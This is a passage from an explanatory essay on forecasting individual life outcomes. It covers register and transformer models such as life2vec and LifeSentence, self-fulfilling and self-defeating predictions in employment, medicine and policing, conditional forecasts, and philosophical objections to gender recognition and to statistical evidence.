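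More data of the same sort would probably not have helped much. The best register model improved very little once it had been trained on data from about 100,000 people. Combining the entries did not help either, and the top five register models all missed the same 21 per cent of new parents. The best model also found fewer of the new parents the later their child was born, with the steepest drop over the first few months. Women who gave birth early in 2021 were already pregnant in 2020, and some of them would have been preparing for the birth in ways that leave a record.

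### A ceiling set by chance

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how accurate any forecast could have been, which nobody had managed for the American families. They could try because doctors know a good deal about the odds of conceiving and of carrying a pregnancy to term. They simulated a population in which only chance could make a forecast wrong.

The researchers sampled, with repeats, from the survey's 1,231 women to create a simulated population with realistic ages, partners and intentions. They gave each simulated person a monthly chance of conceiving and an age at which fertility would end, both drawn at random from medical data. People who had a partner and wanted a child within three years began trying at once, and some pregnancies ended in miscarriage. The only other births were to a few couples whose contraception failed. The researchers then trained a model on age, partnership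 and intention, the only personal facts that mattered in the simulation, and tested it on simulated people who were not in the training data.

The model's F1 depends on what share of births comes from failed contraception. If the share is 1 per cent, the ceiling is 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. About 17 per cent of Dutch births are unplanned, and if failed contraception caused all of them, the ceilings would drop to 0.86 and 0.88. To reach the survey ceiling, the best real model would have to raise its recall from 66 per cent to between 83 and 98 per cent without losing precision. Over the whole survey contest, recall among the high-precision entries rose by 8 percentage points.

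The gap between 0.76 and the ceiling reflects missing information, imperfect methods and luck that the ceiling leaves out, in unknown proportions, so better software could close only part of it. In the simulations by Sivak and colleagues, people never change their minds, and couples always agree and stay together. The researchers did not try to model luck such as losing a job or meeting a new partner, and including it would lower the ceiling. Some of what they treated as chance might be predictable from genes or medical records, which the contestants did not have, and that would raise the ceiling. They think their ceiling is more likely to be too high than too low.

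The rough estimate for this one outcome supports Birhane's view that some uncertainty would remain with any amount of data, at least any data that a government could plausibly collect. But most of the gap between the best register model and a perfect score comes from something other than the chance events in the simulation, and nobody has shown that this part of the gap is permanent.

### Reading a life as a sequence

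Most of these models represent a person's life as a single row of facts. Some researchers think this discards the most useful information, which is the order and timing of events. They instead train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, on people's histories, treating each event like a word or sentence.

The best-known example is life2vec, which Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) described in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*. They used Danish health and work registers from 2008 to 2015, which date events such as hospital visits and pay rises to the day. The tasks included predicting which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the following four years, and how people would answer personality questions, such as whether they often speak on behalf of a group. They presented the results as a reply to the Fragile Families Challenge,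 writing that "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible".

Life2vec scored 0.41 at predicting deaths, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. That was about 11 per cent better than the best of the other methods. It also did significantly better than an older type of neural network on two of the four personality questions. These are real improvements, and early death is hard to predict at those ages, but 0.41 is still far enough from 1 that calling the predictions "accurate" overstates how good they are.

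The Dutch contest compared such methods directly with simpler ones on the register data. One team trained a transformer on about 19 million life sequences. Another turned the records into short written biographies ("books of life") and used them to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model from 2024. Both scored 0.57. A set of decision trees (models that sort people through a series of yes-or-no splits) won with 0.59, using about 100 variables that its builders had chosen by hand. The language model's score overstates its own predictive ability, because each biography included a sentence giving the forecast of another decision-tree model, and the team reported that most of the performance came from that sentence.

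Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) got better results from a larger model in *LifeSentence*. They fine-tuned Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on the histories of about 52,000 people in a long-running German survey, and tested it on 13,000 others. The model received a person's history up to a certain point and had to predict which of 20 types of event, such as a marriage, a diagnosis or a new job, would come next and at what age.

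| | Correct event | Correct event and age |
|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% |
| Decision trees (XGBoost) | 58.2% | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression | 52.9% | 8.6% |

LifeSentence is more than twice as good as its nearest rival at predicting when the next event will happen, and about three percentage points better than decision trees at predicting what it will be. It also correctly predicted 29.8 per cent of the cases in which the next event was death, compared with 10.3 per cent for decision trees.

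But the task is easier than forecasting someone's circumstances six years ahead. Some events follow others almost automatically, as the end of military service follows its start. The researchers also entered retirement at 67 for everyone with no record of retiring earlier, and a model can learn that rule without learning anything about retirement. LifeSentence also generates one possible future without estimating how likely it is. Liu, Xi and colleagues say it needs a sound measure of uncertainty before anyone applies it to individuals.

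Researchers can also apply language models to what people write about themselves. In 1969, as part of a British study of people born in 1958, 11-year-olds wrote essays imagining their lives at 25. Kua, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *No Transformer Beats Six Covariates*, tried to predict from these essays which children would report probable symptoms of depression at 23. About 7 per cent did. They compared these predictions with those of a plain regression on six facts: the child's sex, father's social class, parents' psychiatric history, test scores and two teacher ratings of behaviour.

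The regression gave the higher risk to the right person in 74 per cent of pairs in which one person later had symptoms and the other did not. The best of the seven transformers trained on the essays did so in 67 per cent. For four general language models, which only rated the well-being expressed in each essay, the figure was between 54 and 57 per cent. Adding any of these models' scores to the six facts made no detectable difference to accuracy. Most of what the transformers learned from the essays was information about the child that the six facts already contained.

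The same essays predict some other things better. Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment*, used them to predict the children's test scores at 11 and how far they would go in education. Only the second is a forecast, since the children took the tests at about the age when they wrote the essays. It makes sense that an essay would reveal more about a child's schooling than about her mood twelve years later.

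These studies don't show what the newest models can do, because the general-purpose language models they tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and the largest has 32 billion parameters. The choice was limited partly because of privacy rules. The Dutch registers are kept on computers without internet access, and the German survey's rules forbid researchers to pass its data to outside companies, so both teams needed models they could download and run themselves. The Dutch team also had limited computing time and cut each biography to about three pages. Cantrell and colleagues also left out newer methods, including TabPFN, a model trained in advance to handle many kinds of data table, and call its likely performance an open question. A stronger model might find patterns that these missed, but it would still have to work from the same records, and the Dutch results suggest that information missing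 from those records is a large part of the problem.

### From poor forecasts to unpredictable lives

Freiesleben and Zezulka have examined what would have to be true for the Fragile Families Challenge to show that lives are inherently unpredictable. The teams' forecasts would have to be close to the best that the available data allow, and they may not have been, since the teams had 12,942 variables but only 4,242 families. Missing facts and badly measured outcomes would also have to be ruled out as causes of the failure, but the interviews suggest that they caused some of it. The children were also unusual in that their families were poorer and less secure than most, and 15 is a volatile age.

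Some outcomes are much easier to forecast. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study of Americans in their forties in which predictions of hourly wages reached an R² of 0.53, although total income and employment remained hard to predict, and another study that reported high accuracy for school dropout. Life outcomes may therefore vary too much to have a single level of predictability. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude more narrowly that forecasts from the data usually available are very likely to be poor, particularly for young people and marginalised groups. These are often the people whom child protection agencies and courts want to assess.

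A forecast with a low R² can still be useful. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 families will face eviction next year, and a model divides the 1,000 into two equal groups, one containing 75 of those families and the other 25. The risk is three times as high in the first group, but the model's R² is only about 0.03, the same as the median in Cantrell and colleagues' study. A charity that can visit 500 families would reach 75 of the families facing eviction if it followed the model, and about 50 if it chose at random.

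The same threefold difference would give an R² of about 0.11 if 300 families faced eviction instead of 100. This is one reason *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* treats the R² figures for layoffs, job training and eviction in the Fragile Families Challenge as hard to compare. The base rates of these outcomes were 21, 23 and 6 per cent.

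The charity's model is much less informative about any one family. Of the 500 families in its high-risk half, 425 will keep their homes. That matters a great deal to a family whose landlord sees the list, but hardly at all if the list is only used to offer free advice about rent. A weak forecast may still be better than the judgement of whoever would otherwise choose the families. R² can't be used to check this, because it compares the model's predictions with an average rather than with a person's judgement.

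## Predictions that change what they predict

Institutions usually make forecasts in order to act on them. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments then make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce performativity, the capacity of a prediction to influence the outcome it predicts.

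The bank's forecast is self-fulfilling, because acting on it makes the predicted outcome more likely. Acting on a self-defeating forecast makes the predicted outcome less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives a hospital example of each. If a model warns that a patient will probably be readmitted, follow-up care may prevent the readmission. If a model forecasts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies.

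Zezulka and Genin (2025) point out in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* that people usually want warnings of high risk to prevent the outcomes they predict and assurances of low risk to come true. Zezulka and Genin consider self-fulfilling warnings harder to detect than false assurances, because a false assurance eventually shows up as an error.

The person being predicted can also react. For example, a patient who knows that high-risk patients get extra care might exaggerate their symptoms. In a related process, Hacking's looping effect, people change a category by responding to it.

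Economists and sociologists worried about this long before machine learning. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the problem to a 1928 thesis by the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case, a prediction that makes itself true, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and also Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that forecasts can exist that influence outcomes and still match them, but did not show how to find such forecasts efficiently.

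### Two hundred jobseekers

Suppose 200 jobseekers are alike in every way that matters. Each has a 30 per cent chance of long-term unemployment with coaching and 50 per cent without it. A model gives half of them a risk of 50 per cent and the other half 30 per cent, because of an irrelevant detail such as their postcode. The employment office decides that coaching would be wasted on the high-risk half and coaches only the others.

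| | Forecast risk | Coached | Long-term unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people called high-risk | 50% | No | 50 |
| 100 people called low-risk | 30% | Yes | 30 |

The two groups differ only because the office acted on the forecasts, since nothing about the people themselves made one a worse prospect than another. Yet the model is perfectly calibrated, which means that among people given a risk of 50 per cent, the event happens to 50 per cent, and likewise for every other score. An auditor who compared the forecasts with the outcomes would find nothing wrong. The model's R² is about 0.04, slightly above the median in the American study of 484 outcomes.

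If the office had coached the high-risk half instead, 30 of them and 50 of the others would have become long-term unemployed. The total would still have been 80, but the same forecasts would have looked worse than chance. If the office has only 100 places, the total is 80 whoever gets them, and the problem with the model is that it makes some people look beyond help. If it has 200 places and leaves half of them empty, 20 more people become long-term unemployed than if it had coached everyone.

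Testing the model against old records might expose its flaw. If the office used to coach everybody, the records would show a rate of 30 per cent in both halves. But if it had always refused coaching to the same postcodes, the records would show 50 and 30 per cent, and the model would pass the test.

Zezulka and Genin discuss a similar case based on Austria's employment service. In earlier work on Swiss records, they found that high-risk workers had been less likely to get the most effective training programmes, even though those workers stood to benefit most. A model trained on such records could treat the results of past decisions as facts about the workers.

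### Stable and optimal models

In ordinary machine learning, developers assume that the people they make predictions about come from a fixed distribution, whatever model they use. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with a distribution that depends on the model. They write θ for the model's adjustable numbers and D(θ) for the distribution of people's features and outcomes after an institution starts using that model. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how wrong the model is about a person Z, and E is the average.

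A model is performatively optimal if it has the smallest average loss on the distribution that it produces itself:

θ_PO = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the distribution that the stable model has produced:

θ_PS = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS)

The formulas for optimal and stable models differ only in the last term. To find the optimal model, a developer has to consider how people's outcomes would change under each alternative. To check that a model is stable, the developer holds the outcomes fixed and asks whether another model would have fitted them better. *From Fairness to Infinity* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2024) describes stability as good prediction in hindsight and optimality as counterfactual, since it depends on data that other models would have produced.

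Perdomo and colleagues show how far the two can diverge with a coin-tossing example, which is easier to follow as a story about exams. Suppose 62 per cent of pupils at school A and 38 per cent at school B would pass an exam if nobody forecast their results. Teachers put more effort into pupils they expect to pass, so the pass rate rises by one point for every four points the forecast is above 50 per cent, and falls by one point for every four points it is below.

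| Model | Forecast for A and B | Actual pass rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before anyone used forecasts | 62% and 38% | 65% and 35% | 0.228 |
| Stable | 66% and 34% | 66% and 34% | 0.224 |
| Optimal | 74% and 26% | 68% and 32% | 0.221 |

Retraining leads to the stable model. The first forecast for school A is 62 per cent, but 65 per cent pass. A model retrained on that result forecasts 65, and 65.75 per cent pass. Further retraining moves the forecast towards 66. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. Otherwise, retraining may never converge. They also gave conditions under which stable and optimal models are close together. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) describes a case in which methods that look for a stable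 model end up at the model with the greatest performative loss.

"Optimal" here means only that the model's errors are small. The optimal model in the table exaggerates, forecasting that 74 per cent of pupils at school A will pass when 68 per cent do. It has the lowest error because its exaggeration makes more pupils pass at A and more fail at B, which makes the results easier to predict.

Perdomo's 2025 paper strengthens the results from the 1950s by proving that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, even if outcomes respond to forecasts in sudden jumps. The proof assumes that outcomes stay within a fixed range, that the forecasts change people's outcomes but not their recorded features, and that the forecaster may choose between forecasts at random. Morgenstern was therefore too pessimistic, at least if a calibrated forecast counts as accurate.

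However, Perdomo proves that calibrated predictions may explain none of the variation in outcomes. In his example, any forecast of 50 per cent or less makes the true chance one percentage point higher than the forecast, and any forecast above 50 per cent makes it one point lower, so no single forecast can be right. A forecaster who picks at random between a forecast of 50 per cent and one just above it will be right on average, but the outcome is then a coin toss that the forecasts don't explain. Their average squared error is 0.25, about the worst possible in this example.

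Forecasting zero would reduce the error to 0.01, because the event would then happen only 1 per cent of the time. Forecasting 100 per cent would work equally well. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them. But forecasting zero would not explain the variation either, because giving almost everyone the same outcome removes nearly all of it. The example proves that calibration can be worthless in this way, but not that it often is.

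### An experiment with fixed predictions

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested whether people adapt to predictions about themselves. It used a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take both box A and box B, or only box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only box B, and was otherwise empty. The contents were fixed before participants chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only box B.

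No system made any real predictions, but in an experiment with 601 people, 42 to 45 per cent of those told about an AI took only box B, compared with 15 per cent of those told that a random generator had filled it. In a separate experiment with imaginary decisions, such as whether to attend a second job interview, predictions attributed to a human expert had a somewhat larger effect than those attributed to an AI.

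Another experiment repeated the choice over five rounds with 201 people. The AI always predicted "only box B" for about half of them and "both" for the rest. After each round, participants saw the prediction and what they had won. The share of correct predictions rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, although the predictions never changed. Someone who looked only at the accuracy figures might have thought the AI was learning.

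The payments could explain the rise more simply than faith in AI does. The rise came from the group for whom the AI always predicted "both", so box B was always empty. Anyone in that group who took only box B won nothing, and many learned to take both, as they would have through ordinary trial and error. In the other group, box B always held $3, and people who took only that box could have won $4 by taking both. Their choices hardly changed, which is harder to explain by learning from rewards. But this experiment had no comparison group that faced the same payments without an AI, so it cannot separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the money.

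Many real predictions also affect outcomes through their consequences. The model's forecasts could come true without the jobseekers believing it or even knowing about it. The experiment is good evidence that arbitrary predictions can become more accurate when rewards depend on them, but it involved small sums, online volunteers and only five rounds.

### Accurate models that harm patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, because of its side effects. It trains a model on past patients, all of whom had the treatment, and decides to treat only those whom the model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter expected survival, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond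 better to it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70 per cent of patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months, treated or not. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50 per cent survive with treatment and 30 per cent without. If the hospital stops treating fast-growing tumours because of the model, the gap in survival between the groups grows from 20 percentage points to 40. The model now predicts survival more accurately because 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months.

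Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated on past patients and remains calibrated after doctors start using it to choose treatments, it has made no difference to outcomes. Either the doctors treat each group as they did before, or they have changed the treatment only where doing so has no effect. A hospital that takes steady calibration as a sign of success would therefore approve a model that does not improve treatment.

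A useful model may appear to get worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a warning of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs that keep the patient's blood pressure up, so the warning counts as a false alarm. A hospital that judges the model by its accuracy may then switch off a system that is saving lives.

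Retraining can make the opposite problem, self-fulfilling predictions, worse. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model estimates that patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant have a 9 per cent chance of survival. The hospital refuses ECMO to anyone below 10 per cent, so these patients die. When the developers retrain the model on the new records, its estimate falls to zero. If ECMO later improves, the hospital will have no data showing that such patients could now survive.

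These cases are hypothetical. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used mathematics and simulations, not patient data. They assumed that doctors had previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the model used one yes-or-no fact about each patient. They cite scores for small cell lung cancer that are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from futile treatment, so the kind of policy they worry about exists, but how often it harms patients is unknown.

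A real study in Pittsburgh came close to causing the reverse problem. As Zezulka and Genin recount, a model of deaths from pneumonia predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for others, because doctors had been admitting them straight to intensive care, where they did well. If doctors had used the scores to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would have lost the care that made their scores low.

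### Patrols and recorded crime

Police forecasts can affect which crimes get recorded, even if they don't change how much crime there is. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models one officer and two neighbourhoods. Each day the software sends the officer to a neighbourhood chosen at random, with odds in proportion to the incidents recorded there so far. If the officer finds a crime, it goes into the record and raises the odds that the officer will be sent there again.

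If crime is equally common in two neighbourhoods, the software never detects this, and the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting records and early luck. If an officer finds crime on 10 per cent of visits to one neighbourhood and 11 per cent of visits to the other, all the patrols eventually go to the second.

That result assumes that the software learns only from crimes that officers discover. Most systems also use crimes that residents report, wherever the officer happens to be. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports weaken the loop but do not remove it. Their formula gives these results for the neighbourhoods with rates of 10 and 11 per cent, if residents' reports reflect the true rates:

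| Weight given to residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols in the quieter neighbourhood |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 48%, its share of the crime |

The runaway loop is extreme when all the data come from patrols, but the distortion is under two percentage points when accurate reports get half the weight. Ensign and colleagues also show that changing the input data can remove the loop and let the software learn the true rates.

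A 2016 study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac has been cited as empirical evidence that predictive policing can reinforce its own forecasts, but it was a simulation. Lum and Isaac applied the algorithm of PredPol, a commercial forecasting system, to Oakland's records of drug crime. They compared its forecasts with an estimate, based on public health data, of where drug users lived. When they added the extra crimes that patrols would discover, the forecasts moved far from the estimate and kept pointing to the same neighbourhoods.

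The dispute over how far this happens in practice is largely about the type of crime and the effect of patrols. Drug users rarely report themselves, so nearly all the data on drug use come from the police. Burglary victims often call the police, which would weaken the loop, although victims in some neighbourhoods may be less likely to report. Patrols may also deter crime, as Perdomo and colleagues note. If patrols prevent more incidents than they discover, recorded crime will fall where the police go, and the forecast will be self-defeating. Neither simulation can establish which effect is larger in a real city. That would require crime data that do not depend on where the police patrol.

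### Forecasting the effect of each action

One remedy is to model the effect of the forecast and choose one that will still be right after people have acted on it. Zezulka and Genin object that such a forecast can be accurate and still lead to bad outcomes. Suppose that doctors treat pneumonia patients more intensively the higher their predicted risk of death. For patients with asthma, a low forecast would lead to poor care and many deaths, and a high forecast would lead to good care and few deaths, so both would be wrong. A middling forecast might come true because it would lead to middling care, but more patients would then die than if the forecast had been high.

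A developer who minimises performative loss has a further incentive to make people predictable, like the pupils whose results became easier to guess. In the jobseeker example, if the office could make everyone's failure certain by withholding all help, a forecast of 100 per cent would have no error. Perdomo's framework also allows a loss function that penalises bad outcomes instead of errors. But Zezulka and Genin reply that the forecast then becomes a way of managing the caseworkers. If modellers distort the risk scores to get more women into training, caseworkers may notice and stop trusting the scores. The modellers would also have to decide in advance what counts as a good outcome, and officials may disagree about that.

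Zezulka and Genin prefer to forecast what would happen under each available action. The employment office would get two numbers for each jobseeker, a 30 per cent risk of staying unemployed with coaching and a 50 per cent risk without it. These numbers would be the same for all 200 jobseekers. "High risk" can mean that someone will probably stay unemployed whatever the office does, or that they will unless it helps. Giving both numbers removes this ambiguity, and officials who disagree about whom to help can use the same figures.

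Conditional forecasts can also be right when no ordinary forecast could be. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid outbreak exceeds 50 per cent. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens. Any forecast above 50 per cent therefore makes the chance zero, and any other forecast makes it 100 per cent. But a conditional forecast that there will be an outbreak without distancing and none with it is correct whatever the government does.

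These forecasts are harder to make, because nobody can observe the same jobseeker both with and without coaching. Developers have to compare similar people, and the comparison misleads if something unrecorded affects both who gets help and how well they do. For example, if caseworkers coached the most motivated people, coaching would look more effective than it is. Randomised trials avoid this problem, but many institutions have no trial data to learn from. A forecast can also turn out wrong if hearing it changes how well the action works. A doctor who is told that a patient will do well after admission, for instance, might take less care.

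Conditional forecasts do not remove the incentive to steer decisions either. Suppose a patient has a 50 per cent chance of survival with treatment and none without. If a forecaster reports this, the doctor will treat the patient, and the forecaster will be unable to predict whether the patient lives. A forecaster who claims that treatment is hopeless too may persuade the doctor not to try it. The patient then dies as forecast, and nobody tests the false claim about treatment. Boeken and colleagues prove that standard ways of scoring forecasts generally fail to reward correct ones in such settings. One of their solutions is to tie the forecaster's reward to how well things turn out for the decision-maker.

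Institutions can also test the use of a model directly, by giving it to some randomly chosen hospitals or offices and comparing their outcomes with the rest. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend such trials, as do Balcarcel and colleagues, who warn that they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. If there were enough coaching places for everyone, a trial would show that using the jobseeker model leads to more long-term unemployment. Offices that used it would have about 80 long-term unemployed people in every 200, compared with about 60 in offices that ignored it and coached everyone.

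## When a correct label still wrongs the person

Some critics would say that people can have a complaint even when they are classified correctly. If a camera system correctly labels a passer-by a woman, she could object that only she should say what her gender is. If a court correctly concludes from attendance figures that a man got into a rodeo without paying, he could object that it judged him by what other people did. These objections are independent, so either could hold even if the other failed.

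### Authority over one's own gender

Much of the argument about authority goes back to Os Keyes, a trans researcher at the University of Washington. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) examined 58 papers from 1995 to 2017 on software that recognises gender from faces. About 95 per cent treated gender as having exactly two values, 72 per cent as unchangeable, and 60 per cent as visible in the body. One team wrote that they suspected a photograph labelled "female" showed "a man in a wig", apparently without considering that the person might be trans.

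Keyes also looked at 12 studies that used such software, mostly to research social media. None mentioned trans people. One compared the software's output with how Twitter users described themselves. The two matched for 82 per cent of users who called themselves things like "mom" and 86 per cent of those who used words like "dad".

Those are complaints about accuracy, and a developer might respond by adding trans people to the training data. Some had already done so, and Keyes accepts that in a technical sense they succeeded. The main argument applies to their systems too:

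1. A person's own knowledge settles what gender they are, and other people's judgement does not.
2. Gender recognition software assigns people a gender from outside, without asking them.
3. The software therefore does something that only the person has the standing to do, however often it gets the answer right.

Keyes concludes that a trans-inclusive system of this kind is "a contradiction in terms".

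Many people reject the first premise because they think gender follows from the body. Some feminist philosophers would instead qualify it. Haslanger, for example, has defined being a woman as occupying a certain social position, which depends on how others treat someone as well as on what she knows about herself.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the second premise, because a guess need not be an assignment. Someone who correctly guesses that a colleague is Catholic has not assigned her a religion. Whether a guess amounts to an assignment depends largely on what happens if the person disagrees. Keyes describes proposals for toilets that would alert an operator when a person of the "wrong" gender walked in. The software's output would then override what the person said, at least until somebody intervened. A billboard that shows cars to men and dresses to women also gives people no chance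 to correct it, but its guess has much smaller consequences.

According to VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software*, some ticket machines in Berlin used gender recognition in 2019 to give women a discount for International Women's Day. The purpose was friendly, and most women presumably paid the right price. But a woman misclassified as a man would have had to pay more or persuade someone that she was a woman. A button reading "I am a woman" would have let passengers answer for themselves. Some men would have pressed it too, but that would hardly have mattered for a one-day discount.

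### Illegitimate but valid

Dong and Wang think that people who call gender prediction wrong often confuse its validity as a measurement with its legitimacy, meaning whether it deserves authority over the person. They judge legitimacy by whether a prediction restricts people's capacity to determine their own gender, which includes outward expression and recognition by others as well as private conviction.

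Something can be illegitimate and still be allowed. Dong and Wang draw here on the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held that every restriction of a right infringes it and needs a justification, but only an unjustified restriction violates it.

They sort the existing criticism into three kinds. Some critics object to the act of predicting, which can misgender people, give governments and companies more control over them, and spread the idea that outsiders can read a person's gender. Others object to the norms that software reinforces when it ties gender to faces or names. Some trans people run their photographs through gender classifiers to see whether they pass, and if they dislike the answer they have to change themselves, because the classifier's boundary stays fixed until a developer moves it. Lu and colleagues object to this kind of freezing. The remaining critics object to the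 labels, since many systems offer only "man" and "woman", or put everyone else in a single category.

The woman in front of the camera can't complain of misgendering, because the label is right, but she can still object to the software presuming her gender. The system's damage to norms mainly harms other people, who don't look the way its developers expected, so that damage is more a reason to oppose the system than a wrong done to her.

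Dong and Wang illustrate how legitimacy and validity come apart with four ways of studying inequality at work:

| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Using people's own statements of their gender to measure the pay gap | Using those statements to measure discrimination by online recruiters |
| Illegitimate | Guessing perceived gender from online photographs to measure discrimination by online recruiters | Guessing it from photographs to measure the pay gap |

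Recruiters, like the landlords in the example about race, go by what they see. A manager who underpays women does too, so the pay-gap row is less clear-cut than the table implies. But the general point holds. A nonbinary person whom strangers take for a woman may face the same street harassment as women, and a study that recorded only identity would miss it.

The writer Julia Serano distinguishes traditional sexism, which targets women and femininity, from oppositional sexism, which targets people who depart from gender norms. Dong and Wang argue that predicted gender can measure traditional sexism, but that using it always contributes to oppositional sexism, which it usually fails to detect.

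One of their case studies concerns AI-generated pictures of people. When users ask image generators for doctors or managers, the pictures disproportionately look like men, while pictures of nurses and secretaries disproportionately look like women. To measure this, researchers have to decide what counts as looking like a man or a woman. Nobody is misgendered, because a generated person has no gender identity, only a perceived gender. The criticism of norms and labels still applies, because the researchers have to treat features such as short hair as signs of being a man. Dong and Wang suggest reducing this problem by comparing each picture with groups of reference images instead of classifying it directly.

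Suppose that 800 of 1,000 generated pictures of doctors look like men to most viewers, and the rest look like women. If software misreads 5 per cent of each group, it will count 760 of the 800 as men, plus 10 of the others, for a total of 770. Fifty labels are wrong, but the imbalance is still obvious. If the software instead misread one in five of the women and none of the men, it would count 840 men and exaggerate the imbalance. An audit can therefore produce a roughly accurate count despite many individual errors if they roughly cancel out. Dong and Wang recommend adding up the software's probabilities instead of forcing each picture into a category, which can reduce this kind of bias when the probabilities are calibrated.

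Defenders of prediction can point out that some audits have only predicted labels to use. American law has restricted lenders from recording borrowers' race or sex. The rule was meant to prevent deliberate discrimination, but it also makes discrimination harder to find. In 2013 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated car buyers' race from their surnames and addresses, and found racial disparities in their loans. Companies and politicians who wanted to curb the bureau attacked the method as statistically invalid. Dong and Wang mention this partly to warn critics of prediction that insisting predicted labels never measure anything could give such opponents an argument. Even where auditors have no alternative, Dong and Wang want them to predict something narrow, such as the gender a recruiter would perceive from a CV.

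Another objection is that people guess one another's gender all the time. Dong and Wang reply that people can contest and gradually shift each other's expectations, whereas software stays fixed until its developer updates it. That is true of an automatic toilet door, but a customer may find it just as hard to correct a shop assistant who calls her "sir", and a developer could add a way to correct the machine. Guesses differ in the power behind them and in how easily people can contest them, and a machine's guess is not always worse in these respects. If every guess is illegitimate to some degree, the shop assistant's is too, so calling a guess illegitimate settles very little, and we mostly still have to ask whether a particular use is justified.

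### The man at the rodeo

A standard philosophical example of the other complaint, about being judged by what other people did, comes from Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). Cohen imagines a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say whether one spectator, A, paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that he did not pay is 0.501. Civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, so the organisers should apparently win if they sue him for the admission money.

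Cohen thought this manifestly unjust. The same reasoning would work against everybody else in the seats, so the organisers could collect 1,000 admission fees although 499 people had already paid. He concluded that legal proof does not consist in mathematical probability. In support, he quoted a Massachusetts judge who said that a court could not find that a car of unknown colour was coloured rather than black just because most cars made that year were, and that the court had to actually believe it.

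The trouble remains even when the probability is much higher than 0.501. In a criminal version of the puzzle, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nobody can tell which one took no part. Most philosophers resist convicting a prisoner picked at random, though the chance that he is guilty is 99 per cent.

Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, argues that both examples misdescribe the law. Courts begin with a particular act and ask whether the defendant did it. There were 501 separate fraudulent entries at the rodeo, and the chance that A committed any given one of them is 1 in 1,000. The reply works well for the prison yard if the charge is a particular stab wound. It works less well for the rodeo, because Cohen's organisers want their admission money and need only show that A has not paid it. Schauer also accepts that his argument leaves another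 puzzle unsolved. If a bus injures someone and one company runs most of the buses on the route, the accident is specific, yet people hesitate to hold the company liable based only on its share of the buses.

A flag on a benefit request resembles the bus case because it concerns one identifiable request. A re-arrest score does not concern any particular offence, so by Schauer's account of current law even the highest score could never support a conviction.

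David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered an explanation in 2012 that applies to both the bus and the rodeo. If A had paid, the evidence against him would have been almost the same, with 500 payers instead of 499. A witness who says she saw him climbing the fence would probably not say so if he had used the gate. The facts a fraud model uses can differ in the same way. A claimant's age is the same whether or not he is lying, but a mismatch between the wages he declares and his employer's records would probably not exist if he were honest.

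The organisers in Cohen's example also wanted a court judgment against A, whereas many scores are used only to start an inquiry. Few people would mind if a steward at the rodeo asked A how he got in, so long as the steward asked the others too. The objection is strongest when a decision rests on the score alone.

### Treating someone as an individual

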